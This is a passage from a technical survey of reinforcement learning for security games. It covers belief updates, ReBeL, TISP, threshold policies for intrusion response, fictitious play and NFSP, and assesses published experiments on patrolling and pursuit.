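$$b'(s')=\frac{1}{C}\,Z(o\mid s')\sum_{s,a}b(s)\,\pi_A(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a),$$

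where $C$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the operator puts the chance of an intruder at 0.1. An attacker still outside breaks in with probability 0.2 per step, and an intruder never leaves. Before looking at the alerts, the operator should raise the chance to $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$. Then a burst of alerts arrives, which has probability 0.6 during an intrusion and 0.1 otherwise. The new belief is $\frac{0.28\times0.6}{0.28\times0.6+0.72\times0.1}=0.70$.

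If the attacker is more patient and breaks in with probability 0.02, the same burst of alerts on the same network gives a belief of only 0.45. Only $\pi_A$ has changed, and in self-play $\pi_A$ is still being learned, against a defender whose actions depend on the belief. Whenever the attacker's neural network changes, the same history produces a different belief, so the defender's input changes meaning during training.

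This circularity doesn't arise when there is only one learner. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an operator who must decide when to restart servers that may be compromised. The attacker's strategy is fixed, so the belief depends only on known dynamics. If the attacker changes, someone has to supply an updated model. The paper does not cover an attacker who responds to the defence. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the general point that the other players can no longer be correctly treated as part of the environment once they are learning too.

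The number of hidden states is a separate obstacle, and it affects single learners as well. The exact update takes time proportional to the square of that number, and $K$ servers that are each safe or compromised have $2^K$ states. Hammar and colleagues therefore use a particle filter, which keeps a sample of possible states and estimates each state's probability as its share of the sample. The problem would be worse for a ranger on a 7 by 7 map. With 49 possible positions for the poacher and a possible snare in every cell, a full belief covers about $3\times10^{16}$ combinations.

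Some summaries of hidden information don't depend on the opponent's policy. For example, Lu and colleagues give their pursuers the set of possible hiding places, which can be worked out from just the street map and the last sighting. However, the set gives likely and unlikely hiding places the same weight.

### Public belief states

When both players hide something, each needs a belief about the other and about what the other believes. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the usual solution with a card game. Two players each get one of 52 cards and may fold, call or raise. In a modified version, neither player looks at their own card. On each turn, the player announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold, and a referee who can see the card draws an action using the probabilities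 for that card. Everyone can then update the chances for both hands by Bayes' rule.

The two versions are strategically identical, provided that the players' policies are common knowledge in the original, but the second has no private information. Its state, which Brown and colleagues call a public belief state, is the public record plus 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Each action is now a list of 156 probabilities, so the conversion removes the hidden information but makes the game continuous and much larger.

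The state has to include the beliefs because a position in such a game has no well-defined value without them. Take a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any result involving scissors counts double. The best policy plays rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. When both players use it, each choice has an expected value of zero. A program that looked one move ahead, as chess programs do, would therefore have no basis for choosing that mixture over any other. It would also need the probability with which it makes each choice, because the opponent's best reply depends on those probabilities.

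ReBeL, the program in the 2020 paper, learns the values of public belief states by self-play. From the current belief state, it solves a short stretch of the game, using a value network to score the positions at the end. The solution becomes a training example for the network, and ReBeL then repeats the process from one of those positions. Brown and colleagues proved that ReBeL converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and it beat a top professional at two-player no-limit poker.

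Many security games need a belief for only one player. In a one-sided partially observed stochastic game, the state changes from step to step, one player sees everything, and the other receives only noisy observations. If the attacker is the informed player, it can compute the defender's belief because it sees whatever the defender sees. Both policies then take that belief as input, and the attacker's policy also takes the true state. In the larger intrusion game in *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023), information is hidden from both players, so each needs a belief.

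### Hidden attacker types and training from the last round

The method that beat the recurrent network in the ten-round security game of Chen and colleagues is called Temporal-Induced Self-Play (TISP). Its belief is a probability for each possible attacker type. If type $\lambda$ takes the observed action $a$ with probability $\pi_\lambda(a)$, then

$$b'_\lambda=\frac{\pi_\lambda(a)\,b_\lambda}{\sum_{\lambda'}\pi_{\lambda'}(a)\,b_{\lambda'}}.$$

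Suppose the two types are equally likely, and that type 1 attacks the left target with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.3. After an attack on the left, the defender should believe the attacker is type 1 with probability $0.45/0.60=0.75$.

TISP reduces the circularity by training the last round first. No later belief matters in that round, so the two sides play a one-round game. TISP stores the resulting values and works backward, training each earlier round as a one-round game in which the stored values stand in for the rest of the game. While it trains one round, the policies for all later rounds stay fixed. This requires a simulator that can start a game at any round with any belief, but it lets TISP train on every belief, including those that ordinary self-play rarely reaches.

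Within each round, TISP picks a set of belief points and trains a separate network for each. For a belief between the points, it averages the networks' outputs, giving nearby points more weight. Brown and colleagues object to training on arbitrary beliefs in poker, which would be like learning Go from randomly placed stones, because most such situations never occur in play. The objection matters little with two attacker types, because the belief is one number and evenly spaced points can cover its whole range. It matters more as types are added. With three types, TISP's average error rose from 0.88 to 1.89.

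Using a belief as input also changes the policy gradient. With a belief input, the gradient of the attacker's value becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid b,s)\;+\;\gamma\,\nabla_\theta b'\,\nabla_{b'}V(b',s')\,\big].$$

The familiar first term rewards actions that turn out well. The second accounts for how changing the policy changes what the defender will infer. In the example above, type 1 could cut its probability of attacking on the left from 0.9 to 0.3. An attack there would then leave the defender's belief at 0.5, so the defender would learn nothing about the attacker's type. With the second term, the learner can take into account the benefit of concealing its type in this way, or of revealing it.

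Chen and colleagues tested the term in a two-round game where the first player does better by revealing its type, although hiding it earns a small immediate reward. With the term, the two types learned to behave differently and earned 5.99 and 5.26, while without it both types took the small reward and earned 0.97. The policies learned without the term were also close to an equilibrium, but a worse one for both players. In this game, the term helped the learner find a better equilibrium but didn't make its policy harder to exploit.

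### Why the belief alone did worse than a recurrent network

The ten-round results, with two types and two targets, separate the contributions of the parts.

| Method | Average error, zero-sum | Worst of five games, zero-sum | Average error, payoffs not strictly opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TISP | 0.88 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| Recurrent network, ordinary self-play | 15.2 | 31.8 | 34.6 |
| Belief input and backward training | 27.5 | 42.5 | 83.0 |
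| Belief input alone | 101.2 | 111.8 | 89.2 |

A belief input on its own gave the worst result in every column. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the network. In equilibrium, a small change in the belief can switch the best action completely, and they found that a single network often failed to reproduce such sharp changes. Separate networks at fixed belief points don't have to reproduce them. Ordinary self-play also explores badly. Backward training corrects this and reduces the error from 101 to 27.5. Adding belief points reduces it further to 0.88, but they were not tested without backward training, so each part's share of the improvement may depend on the order in which the parts are added.

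The shifting meaning of the belief probably hurt performance too, though no experiment isolates this effect. The belief input for a given history changes whenever the opponent's network changes, while a recurrent network receives the raw history, which stays the same throughout training. The recurrent network did better than the belief-only network, but Chen and colleagues judged that both did only slightly better than random play.

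These errors are visible in how the players move in a second game. On an 8 by 8 grid, one player is secretly an ally or an enemy, each with its own destination, and the other player may tag it. Tagging an enemy gains 10 points and tagging an ally loses 20, so tagging is worthwhile only if the tagger's belief that it faces an enemy exceeds 2/3. The belief-only policy sent the enemy straight up and the ally straight left, so the first move revealed the type. Under TISP's policy, the enemy goes up with probability 0.93 and the ally with probability 0.84, so an upward first move raises the belief in an enemy only from 0.50 to 0.53. When Chen and colleagues trained fresh opponents to exploit each policy, the enemy lost 9.3 with the belief-only policy, 2.7 with the recurrent network and 2.4 with TISP. TISP needed 10 million samples and about 20 hours, compared with 2 million and 7 hours for the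 simpler methods.

### The exact solver's limit and impossible actions

For short games, an exact solver is the better choice. With two targets, the mathematical programme that Chen and colleagues used for comparison had errors of around $10^{-5}$ at six rounds, where TISP, in a version that knows the rules, had 0.21. From seven rounds on, the solver ran out of memory. TISP continued to ten rounds with an error of 0.47, and Chen and colleagues put its error on the games beyond the solver's reach at about 0.1 per cent of the total payoff. They also proved a bound for the zero-sum case. After $T$ training iterations on a game of $L$ rounds, neither player can gain more than

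$$L\Big(dU+\frac{c}{\sqrt{T}}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the greatest distance from any belief to the nearest sampled point, $c$ is a constant of the learning method, and $U$ is the number of rounds times the range of payoffs in one round. Long games therefore need much more closely spaced points.

In real use the defender doesn't know the attacker's policy, so it updates its belief with the attacker policy learned in training. The belief may then no longer be a true probability, but it is still a fixed calculation inside a rule that turns observations into actions. If that rule is an equilibrium policy, it still guarantees the defender the value of the game against any attacker.

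If the attacker takes an action to which the trained policy gives zero probability for every type, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and TISP resets the belief to uniform. With two types, a defender who was 95 per cent sure of the type goes back to treating both as equally likely. Very small probabilities can also make the belief unreliable. If the trained policy gives a rare action a probability of 0.002 for type 1 and 0.0001 for type 2, one occurrence moves the belief in type 1 from 0.50 to 0.95, although training provides little incentive to make either probability accurate.

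### Intrusion response with a one-number belief

The intrusion game of Hammar and Stadler is a one-sided partially observed stochastic game with three states: no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over. Each player chooses between "stop" and "continue" at every step. The attacker can stop twice, once to begin the intrusion and once to abort it. The defender can stop seven times, and each stop triggers the next in a fixed series of increasingly drastic measures, from revoking user certificates to blocking the gateway to everyone. Both sides know how many stops remain. The defender sees only the volume of alerts, so its belief is the single number $b$, the probability that an intrusion is under way.

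For any fixed attacker policy, some best response for the defender is a set of thresholds. With $l$ stops left, the defender stops exactly when $b\ge\alpha_l$, and the threshold is never lower with fewer stops left. A simplified calculation that ignores the future shows why. With one stop left, let a stop during an intrusion earn 10, a stop without one cost 4, and each step of undetected intrusion cost 2. Stopping now beats waiting by

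$$10b-4(1-b)+2b=16b-4,$$

which rises with $b$ and crosses zero once, at $b=0.25$. The game divides the reward and the cost of a stop by the number of stops left, so with seven left the crossing falls to 1/7.

The full proof must show that this single crossing still holds once future rewards are counted. It assumes that high alert counts are relatively more likely during an intrusion. More alerts then always mean a higher belief, and a higher belief now makes higher beliefs at the next step more likely. For the defender, Hammar and Stadler reuse their earlier result for a fixed attacker. For the attacker, they use induction, which requires that the defender never become less likely to stop as its belief rises. They start with a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly apply the update for the attacker's optimal value. Each pass preserves the property that an intrusion in progress is worth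 less the more likely the defender is to stop. Breaking off is always worth zero, so if it is the best choice at one belief, it is also the best at every higher one. The attacker's best response therefore also consists of thresholds, on the defender's probability of stopping.

Hammar and Stadler checked the assumption about alerts by fitting the alert distributions to measurements from 23,000 time steps. They found that almost all of the roughly 72 million inequalities that express the assumption hold.

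### Threshold Fictitious Self-Play

The theorem reduces learning a policy to learning seven numbers for the defender and fourteen for the attacker, who needs one set before the intrusion and another during it. Threshold Fictitious Self-Play (T-FP) searches for these numbers.

1. Both players start with random thresholds.
2. One player's current policy stays fixed while the other learns a best response. The learner nudges all its thresholds at once, each randomly up or down, and plays a simulated game. It then plays another with every nudge reversed. The difference between the two results gives an estimated slope for each threshold, and the learner takes a small step uphill. It repeats this many times.
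3. The learner adds the finished thresholds to a list of all its past best responses.
4. The players swap roles and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Each player's new policy is to pick at random from its own list.
6. The program estimates how much either side could still gain with a best response, and returns to step 2 until the gain is small enough.

A hard threshold would give the search no slope to follow, so T-FP uses a steep curve instead. With a threshold of 0.5, the defender stops with probability 0.02 at a belief of 0.45 and 0.98 at a belief of 0.55.

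T-FP converged within about 100 of its 500 rounds, and a full run took about five hours on one graphics processor. It converged much faster than neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which works in a similar way but trains general networks with no built-in threshold structure. Hammar and Stadler also compared T-FP with heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a dynamic programming method made for one-sided games. HSVI brought its own error bound below 5 within an hour, sooner than they had expected, and they concluded that T-FP and HSVI converge about equally well. The two methods measure error differently, so a finer ranking isn't possible. T-FP's advantage over NFSP comes from the threshold theorem and would disappear in a game that lacks such a structure.

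HSVI also computes the value of the game at each belief. The defender's worst position is at about $b=0.25$ rather than at 0.5, where it is completely unsure, because at 0.5 it starts using up its measures before the attack has begun.

Hammar and Stadler tested the result outside the simulator by building an emulated company network of 31 devices in software containers, with simulated clients and a real intrusion detection system, Snort. The attacker ran actual port scans, password guessing and known exploits. Intrusions lasted an average of two 30-second steps against the learned policy and three against a rule based on Snort's own recommendations. The learned policy blocked more attack traffic than any other defence tested. It also blocked slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule. A defender that reacted to every alert cut intrusions to almost nothing, but only because it had usually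 taken all seven measures before any attack began.

Scores on the emulated network nearly matched those in the simulator, which is good evidence that the alert model was accurate but weaker evidence of how the defender would do against real attackers. The attackers in these tests came from the same training as the defender, and the alert model was built from measurements on the same emulated network. The game also covers only the timing of actions, so the intruder picks its commands at random, and the defender cannot change the order of its measures.

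### When the model behind the belief is wrong

The earlier papers in Hammar's later thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), assume a perfect model, which the thesis calls unrealistic. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, replace this assumption with a conjecture. Each player has a list of candidate models, which may not include the true one. At every step the defender updates the probabilities of the candidates by Bayes' rule and draws one. It computes its belief about the network using the attacker policy that this model implies, then plans a few steps ahead as if the model and policy were correct. The attacker's policy in the belief update is therefore an estimate that the defender can revise as evidence comes in.

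They proved that the conjectures converge to the candidates that best fit the observations, provided that the true model stops changing. If play also converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to the best-fitting model among its candidates. This is a weaker guarantee than a Nash equilibrium, since the best fit may still be poor. In a simulated game with 64 servers, the defender's cost rose with the error in its conjecture. The proof also requires that at least one candidate assign positive probability to whatever happens, which rules out the zero-over-zero case that TISP has to patch.

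The experiments cover less than the theory. In one simulation every attack succeeded, although the defender's candidates put the probability of success between 0 and 0.8, and the conjecture settled on the candidates that fitted best. But in the comparison with Snort on an emulated network, the alert distribution switched between two versions that were both among the defender's candidates, so the comparison tested adaptation to a change the designers had foreseen.

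The same paper reports that, on the larger game, the new method converged in 7 to 195 minutes, depending on the number of candidates, and NFSP in about 919. HSVI, which had done well on the three-state game, did not converge. Hammar and colleagues warn that the methods aim at different kinds of equilibrium, so the times are only roughly comparable. Hammar and Li (2025), in *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification*, continue this line of work with beliefs rounded to a finite set.

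Other recent work on beliefs for incident response has a single learner and no adapting attacker. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) infers the sequence of attack steps, checks it in a replica of the network, and plans the recovery under the dynamics that this sequence implies. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) discusses planners that hand the belief calculation to a separate module. Unknown model parameters can be added to the hidden state, though this makes the belief larger. None of the paper's guarantees hold if the model is wrong.

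Moderate errors in the belief may do little damage. *Gather or Act?* (2026) trains a policy that decides whether to collect more evidence about an incident or act at once, and deliberately distorts the beliefs used to make its training labels. Over- or underweighting the evidence, or shifting the prior odds by a factor of 2.7, did no measurable harm across all decisions. On a harder set of cases, shifting the prior towards a link fault gave significantly worse results. Labels that committed fully to one cause also did significantly worse on these cases, although that effect was no longer statistically clear when the scoring used the true cause. These results suggest that designers should use beliefs that spread probability over several causes.

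How far this tolerance extends to games is an open question. A link breaks regardless of what the operator believes, but an attacker who knows the defender's alert model can choose the tools for which that model is least accurate. An error that is harmless on average could therefore be damaging against an attacker who looks for it.

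## Learning against the opponent's average play

Updating beliefs requires a policy for the attacker, and training a policy network requires an opponent. In self-play, training produces both, so the result depends on how two learners behave when each is the other's opponent. In the simplest method, both sides learn at once, each against the other's latest policy. Their policies can cycle, as in the inspection game described earlier, which is small enough to calculate the harm from cycling by hand.

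### Both sides learning at once

With two periods and one inspection left, the equilibrium inspector inspects now with probability 1/3, and the position is worth 1/3 to the attacker. Suppose instead that each side plays a pure policy and they take turns switching to a best response.

| Step | Inspector | Attacker | Attacker's gain | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspects | Waits | 1 | The inspector switches to holding back |
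| 2 | Holds back | Waits | 0 | The attacker switches to striking |
| 3 | Holds back | Strikes | 1 | The inspector switches to inspecting |
| 4 | Inspects | Strikes | −1 | The attacker switches to waiting, which restores step 1 |

The inspector inspects in two of the loop's four steps. If it drew one of these four policies at random, it would inspect half the time, and an attacker who waited would gain 1/2 instead of 1/3. This weakness is not visible in the training scores, because the attacker's gains over the loop average 1/4, so the inspector appears to do better than any inspector can guarantee.

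Smaller learning steps don't remove the problem. If the inspector inspects with probability $p$ and the attacker strikes with probability $q$, the attacker expects to gain $p+q-3pq$. A simultaneous gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the two probabilities to

$$p+\eta(3q-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad q+\eta(1-3p).$$

Each such step multiplies the pair's distance from the equilibrium point (1/3, 1/3) by $\sqrt{1+9\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by 4.4 per cent per step and doubles about every 16 steps. The pair circles the equilibrium in widening loops until either probability reaches 0 or 1.

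Training both sides can also fail for reasons other than cycling. Zhuang and colleagues trained police and fugitive networks on a street map of Mumbai with realistic travel times. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. The police network caught the trained fugitive in 2 per cent of 1,000 simulated chases. It never caught a fugitive who ran to the nearest exit, whereas a hand-written rule that sends officers to the most threatened exits caught that fugitive every time. The experiment doesn't show whether the police network had cycled or had never learned to guard an exit.

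### Fictitious play by hand

In 1951, George Brown proposed fictitious play as a remedy for cycling. Each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play rather than to its latest move.

In the position above, the attacker should strike if the inspector has inspected in less than a third of past rounds, and wait if in more. The inspector should inspect if the attacker has struck in more than a third of past rounds, and hold back if in less. At exactly one third, both moves are equally good, and in the table below the inspector then inspects and the attacker strikes. The inspector moves first in each round, and the attacker responds to the updated average.

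| Round | Inspector | Share of inspections so far | Attacker | Share of strikes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspects | 1 | Waits | 0 |
| 2 | Holds back | 1/2 | Waits | 0 |
| 3 | Holds back | 1/3 | Strikes | 1/3 |
| 4 | Inspects | 1/2 | Waits | 1/4 |
| 5 | Holds back | 2/5 | Waits | 1/5 |
| 6 | Holds back | 1/3 | Strikes | 1/3 |
| 7 | Inspects | 3/7 | Waits | 2/7 |
| 8 | Holds back | 3/8 | Waits | 1/4 |
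| 9 | Holds back | 1/3 | Strikes | 1/3 |

The moves still repeat, now every three rounds, but each repetition changes the average less. After 100 rounds the share of inspections is 0.34, and the attacker can gain at most 0.34 against that average. Averaging the four-step loop in the previous table gave 1/2 no matter how long it ran. The difference is that in fictitious play the players respond to the average.

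Convergence is not always this smooth. If both players respond simultaneously to the previous round's averages, with the same first moves and tie-breaking, the share of inspections overshoots. It is 0.69 after 13 rounds, 0.26 after 35 and 0.50 after 52. The swings shrink, but each one lasts longer than the one before.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. The theorem does not cover the latest best responses. In the table, the inspector either inspects or holds back in each round and never plays the equilibrium probability of 1/3. Anyone who trains a defender this way therefore has to deploy the average strategy.

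### Neural fictitious self-play

In a large sequential game nobody can compute an exact best response or write down the average of thousands of policies. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced each of these with a neural network and called the result neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). Each player has a best-response network, which estimates Q-values, and an average network, which outputs action probabilities. Each player also has two memories. Training then repeats these steps:

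1. Before each game, each player picks which of its networks to use. With probability $\eta$, usually 0.1, it plays the best-response network, with an occasional random move for exploration. Otherwise it plays the average network.
2. During the game, the player stores every transition (situation, action, reward and next situation) in its first memory, which overwrites the oldest entries when full.
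3. If the player is using its best-response network in this game, it also stores each situation and the action it chose there in its second memory.
4. The best-response network learns from the first memory by Q-learning. This memory holds recent games against the opponent's mixture of policies, so the network learns a best response to that mixture.
5. The average network learns from the second memory to imitate the player's own past best responses, by raising the probability of the stored actions.

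At the end, the average network is the answer, and the best-response network is scaffolding.

The second memory can hold only part of the training history but must represent all of it equally, so it uses reservoir sampling. Once the memory holds its maximum of $k$ entries, the $n$th entry goes in with probability $k/n$ and replaces a randomly chosen old one. Every entry seen so far is then equally likely to be in the memory. Heinrich and Silver's reservoir held 2 million moves, so after 20 million moves the first had the same one-in-ten chance of being in it as the latest. When they replaced the reservoir with a window of recent moves, training diverged. A window yields the average of only the last few best responses, so the players go back to chasing each other's recent strategies, which fictitious play is meant to prevent.

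Each player uses its best-response network with probability $\eta$ and its average network otherwise, because neither network is enough alone. If both players always used their average networks, neither would produce any best-response moves for the second memory. If both always used their best-response networks, each would learn to beat the other's latest policy. A small $\eta$ also shows the opponent slightly where the average is heading. Suppose the inspector's average probability of inspecting is 0.4 and its current best response is not to inspect. With $\eta=0.1$, the attacker faces an inspector who inspects with probability 0.36, and it still does best to wait. With $\eta=0.5$, the probability is 0.2, and the attacker strikes, which is the best response to the inspector's latest policy but not to its average. In Heinrich and Silver's tests, NFSP with $\eta=0.5$ stopped improving early.

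They ran these tests on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, where they could compute exploitability exactly. NFSP reached 0.06, a level that an exact tabular version of fictitious play typically needs about 1,000 passes through the whole game to reach. Larger networks came closer to equilibrium. Ordinary deep Q-learning diverged. In limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized game, NFSP approached the strength of the best programs of the time without their hand-made simplifications of the game. Later evidence weakens the case for NFSP as a general choice. Rudolph and colleagues found in about 7,000 training runs that methods of this family did not outperform ordinary policy gradients.

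### What a single average network can lose

The average of two sequential policies is not simply the average of their action probabilities. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the shares of past games in which a player used policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let $x_1(s)$ and $x_2(s)$ be the probabilities that each policy's own moves lead to situation $s$. Heinrich and Silver give the single policy that reproduces the mixture as

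$$\sigma(s,a)\;\propto\;\lambda_1x_1(s)\pi_1(s,a)+\lambda_2x_2(s)\pi_2(s,a).$$

The average policy at $s$ weights each past policy by how likely that policy was to reach $s$. NFSP applies these weights without computing them, because its second memory contains moves at $s$ only from games that reached $s$.

The formula assumes perfect recall. In the full inspection game, with three periods and two inspections, the inspector's past best responses might be whole schedules in equilibrium proportions: 1/7 for periods 1 and 2, 2/7 for periods 1 and 3, and 4/7 for periods 2 and 3. An average network that also receives the number of inspections left then learns the equilibrium policy.

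Five games in seven have an inspection in the second period, so a network whose only input is the period number learns to inspect then with probability 5/7, whatever happened in the first period. An attacker who waits can then strike safely in the third period whenever the inspector has used both inspections, which happens with probability $3/7\times5/7=15/49$, or about 0.31. Equilibrium play concedes 1/7. The averaged network also does worse than the best period-only policy, which concedes 1/5, although a period-only network could play each schedule in the average and the mixture of schedules was perfect.

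The inspector could avoid this loss by storing the schedules themselves and drawing one before each game, as Threshold Fictitious Self-Play does with its past best responses. Each of those responses is a handful of numbers, but thousands of past policies take a lot of storage when each is a large network. NFSP therefore uses a second network to compress its past policies into a single network.

### Replaying old moves and old opponents

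Some simpler methods also train against the opponent's past play, but without a network that learns its average. In *Policy Learning for Continuous Space Security Games Using Neural Networks*, Kamra, Gupta and colleagues study a forest-protection game. Eight guards hide anywhere in a circular forest while eight lumberjacks walk in from the edge, cut the trees around a chosen spot and leave. Each side chooses once, so the game isn't sequential, but the choices are points on a continuous map, so there is no finite list of actions to average over. Their method, OptGradFP, stores every action either side has played, and each player takes small policy gradient steps against a random sample of the opponent's past actions.

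The size of the memory made a large difference. The best-responding attacker gained 661 against guards trained by alternating best responses, 481 against guards trained by gradient steps with no memory of past play, and 398 against guards trained with the full memory. Using the full memory increased training time from about an hour to about three and a half hours. These scores understate how exploitable the guards were, because the test attacker was only the best of 25 random plans.

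OptGradFP also deploys the current policy, because Kamra and colleagues saw no practical way to average policies over a continuous map. In rock-paper-scissors, where they could compute the average policy, it settled sooner than the current policy, which kept oscillating around a probability of 1/3 for each move. They recommend using the average policy wherever it is available.

An opponent pool stores whole policies instead of single actions. Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, used one in a small intrusion game on four connected computers, including the attacker's own and one that holds the target data. In each round, the attacker scans a machine or strengthens one of four kinds of attack on it, and the defender strengthens one of four defences or improves a machine's ability to detect attacks. An attack succeeds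 when its strength exceeds the matching defence. Each failed attempt risks detection, which ends the game. Every 50 training iterations, the program adds both sides' current policies to the pool, and the learners sometimes train against an opponent drawn from it.

Against a fixed opponent, the learners converged after about 500 iterations to nearly deterministic policies. When both sides learned, their policies spread probability over several actions, as expected in a game where a predictable defender loses. In the two scenarios with strong initial defences, the attacker's win rate stabilised after about 1,000 iterations. In the third, where every machine was weakly defended, the win rate oscillated with growing amplitude for the rest of the 10,000 iterations, despite the opponent pool. Hammar and Stadler conclude that convergence remains a challenge.

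The growing oscillation resembles the outward spiral of the gradient players in the inspection game, though the paper doesn't test that explanation. Training against the pool differs from fictitious play in two ways that may matter. First, the paper draws half of the opponents from the pool, so the current opponent keeps a large influence, and NFSP stalled when its equivalent setting was that high. Second, the program deploys the latest policy instead of an average. Even the stable curves show only that the two learners had stopped gaining on each other. Hammar and Stadler did not train a fresh attacker to find weaknesses in the final defender.

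### Chasing a fugitive through a city

Xue and colleagues applied NFSP to the road-network chase in which the police track the fugitive by GPS. Their system, NSG-NFSP, uses the best-response network described earlier, which scores each legal joint move of the officers separately. The average network has the same design but converts the scores into probabilities.

Xue and colleagues also changed how the fugitive learns. A fugitive that chooses one junction at a time takes a long time to find any route to an exit. Meanwhile, the police practise against a very weak opponent, and the fugitive's bad moves fill the memory that defines its average policy. The researchers therefore let the fugitive choose an exit instead. It tracks the average result of each exit over its last 10,000 games, picks the best one as its best response, and follows a randomly drawn route there. Its average policy comes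 from how often it has picked each exit. In one in ten of its other games, it picks an exit at random so that every exit keeps getting tried.

On grids of 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 with short time limits, NSG-NFSP won about 0.8 of chases in the worst case, and removing the move-scoring, the matching average network or the exit-choosing fugitive caused a steep drop. On the smaller grid the best result of a sampling version of CFR was 0.22 before it ran out of memory. The larger tests put four officers against a fugitive that a separate network trained to beat them:

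| Network and time limit | NSG-NFSP | Officers moving at random |
|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15 grid, 70 steps | 0.1770 | 0.0730 |
| 15 by 15 grid, 90 steps | 0.1205 | 0.0715 |
| 15 by 15 grid, 300 steps | 0.0825 | 0.0675 |
| Singapore roads, 30 steps | 0.1225 | 0.0230 |
| Singapore roads, 300 steps | 0.0720 | 0.0055 |
| Manhattan roads, 300 steps | 0.4350 | 0.0385 |

Officers who always took the shortest path towards the fugitive never won, because the trained fugitive always found a route they did not cover. An exact solver ran out of memory on the grid and Singapore games.

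The scores on the grid fall by half as the time limit grows from 70 to 300 steps. Part of this fall may be unavoidable, since more time gives the fugitive more routes, and nobody knows the value of games this large. At 300 steps the advantage over random movement is within the margin of error. Xue and colleagues saved the police network after each million games and reported the best of the five versions, which they chose using the same test that produced the reported score. With the 70-step limit, the first version was the best, scoring 0.177. After five million games the network scored 0.057, less than the random officers. This decline is more troubling than the fall with longer time limits, because fictitious play should get closer to equilibrium with more rounds. It suggests that the learned best responses or the learned average had become less accurate approximations.

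NSGZero, a later system for the same kind of chase, drops fictitious play. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, with neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Zhuang and colleagues ran both systems in GraphChase, their test platform, on small grids where they knew the exact answer. On a 7 by 7 grid where perfect police catch the fugitive half the time, NSG-NFSP scored 0.44 and NSGZero 0.33. Where perfect police always succeed, NSG-NFSP scored 0.64 and NSGZero 1.00. But a second table in the same paper gives NSG-NFSP 0.98 and NSGZero 0.74 for what appears to be the same game, so these results do not show which system is better.

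The two methods' results differ more on real maps. NSGZero scored above 0.98 on maps of Mumbai, Singapore, Scotland Yard and the area around the Sydney Opera House, where NSG-NFSP ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. On the Manhattan map, which has 620 junctions, NSGZero scored 0.006 and NSG-NFSP scored 0.41. Both scored essentially zero on the Times Square map. The paper gives no exact game value for that map, so it is possible that the officers start too far away to win.

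These scores probably overstate how well the police do. For each exit, GraphChase draws several routes at random and averages the police's results over them, then uses the average for the exit where the police do worst. A fugitive that picked the best route to its exit would do better than this average.

Neither system performs well when the game changes after training. When Zhuang and colleagues doubled the time limit on the half-winnable grid from four steps to eight without retraining, NSG-NFSP's score fell from 0.47 to 0.11 and NSGZero's from 0.40 to 0.22. Policies trained on equal-length roads also did much worse once the roads had different travel times. Size was a bigger problem because the GraphChase versions list every possible escape route before training, and on a 30 by 30 grid they were still listing routes after two days.

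### A drone that has to recharge

Mareddy's study of a battery-limited patrol drone shows how easily a learning curve can mislead. In *Adversarial Patrolling with Drones*, Klaška, Kučera and Řehák had earlier studied a drone that must reach a refill station before it runs out of energy, and argued that the usual model of an attacker who can wait indefinitely doesn't suit that setting. Mareddy adds learning for both the drone and the attacker. The attacker may strike repeatedly over 200 steps, and the drone stops an attack if it reaches the target within three steps of the alarm.

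In the first version of the paper, two deep Q-learning networks trained against each other. Over five runs, the drone stopped an average of 25 per cent of attacks in the first half of training and 9 per cent in the second. Mareddy interpreted this as cycling, followed by collapse when the attacker settled on a strategy that the drone couldn't counter.

The battery, however, held only 12 units. Mareddy also tested a hand-written defender that stays near the targets as long as it can against a worst-case attacker, for a range of battery sizes:

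| Battery size | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

With a 12-unit battery, this defender stops nothing because the drone spends its charge travelling. The learned drone may therefore have declined because the attacker learned that the drone could not stop it, and Mareddy acknowledges that the battery size partly explains the collapse. Runs with 16 to 32 units are better evidence of instability. The drone's success rate peaked at 51 to 66 per cent, depending on the battery, but averaged only 23 to 30 per cent, so the learners found good policies but did not keep them.

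The first version also reported early signs that NFSP stabilises where independent learning does not. With a battery of 20 units, the average network stopped about 87 per cent of attacks after roughly 2,500 games in one run, while a second run was noisier. With the same battery, the hand-written defender had stopped only 25 per cent against a worst-case attacker. Mareddy did not train a fresh attacker against the NFSP defender, so the 87 per cent could reflect a weak opponent as easily as a strong defence.

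Mareddy calls the result preliminary, pending five full runs and a measurement of exploitability. NFSP's scores in NSG-NFSP fell with further training, which is another reason not to rely on one stable run. The theory behind NFSP allows inexact best responses only if the errors shrink as training proceeds, and neural networks are not guaranteed to meet that condition.

### Solving for the equilibrium instead of chasing it

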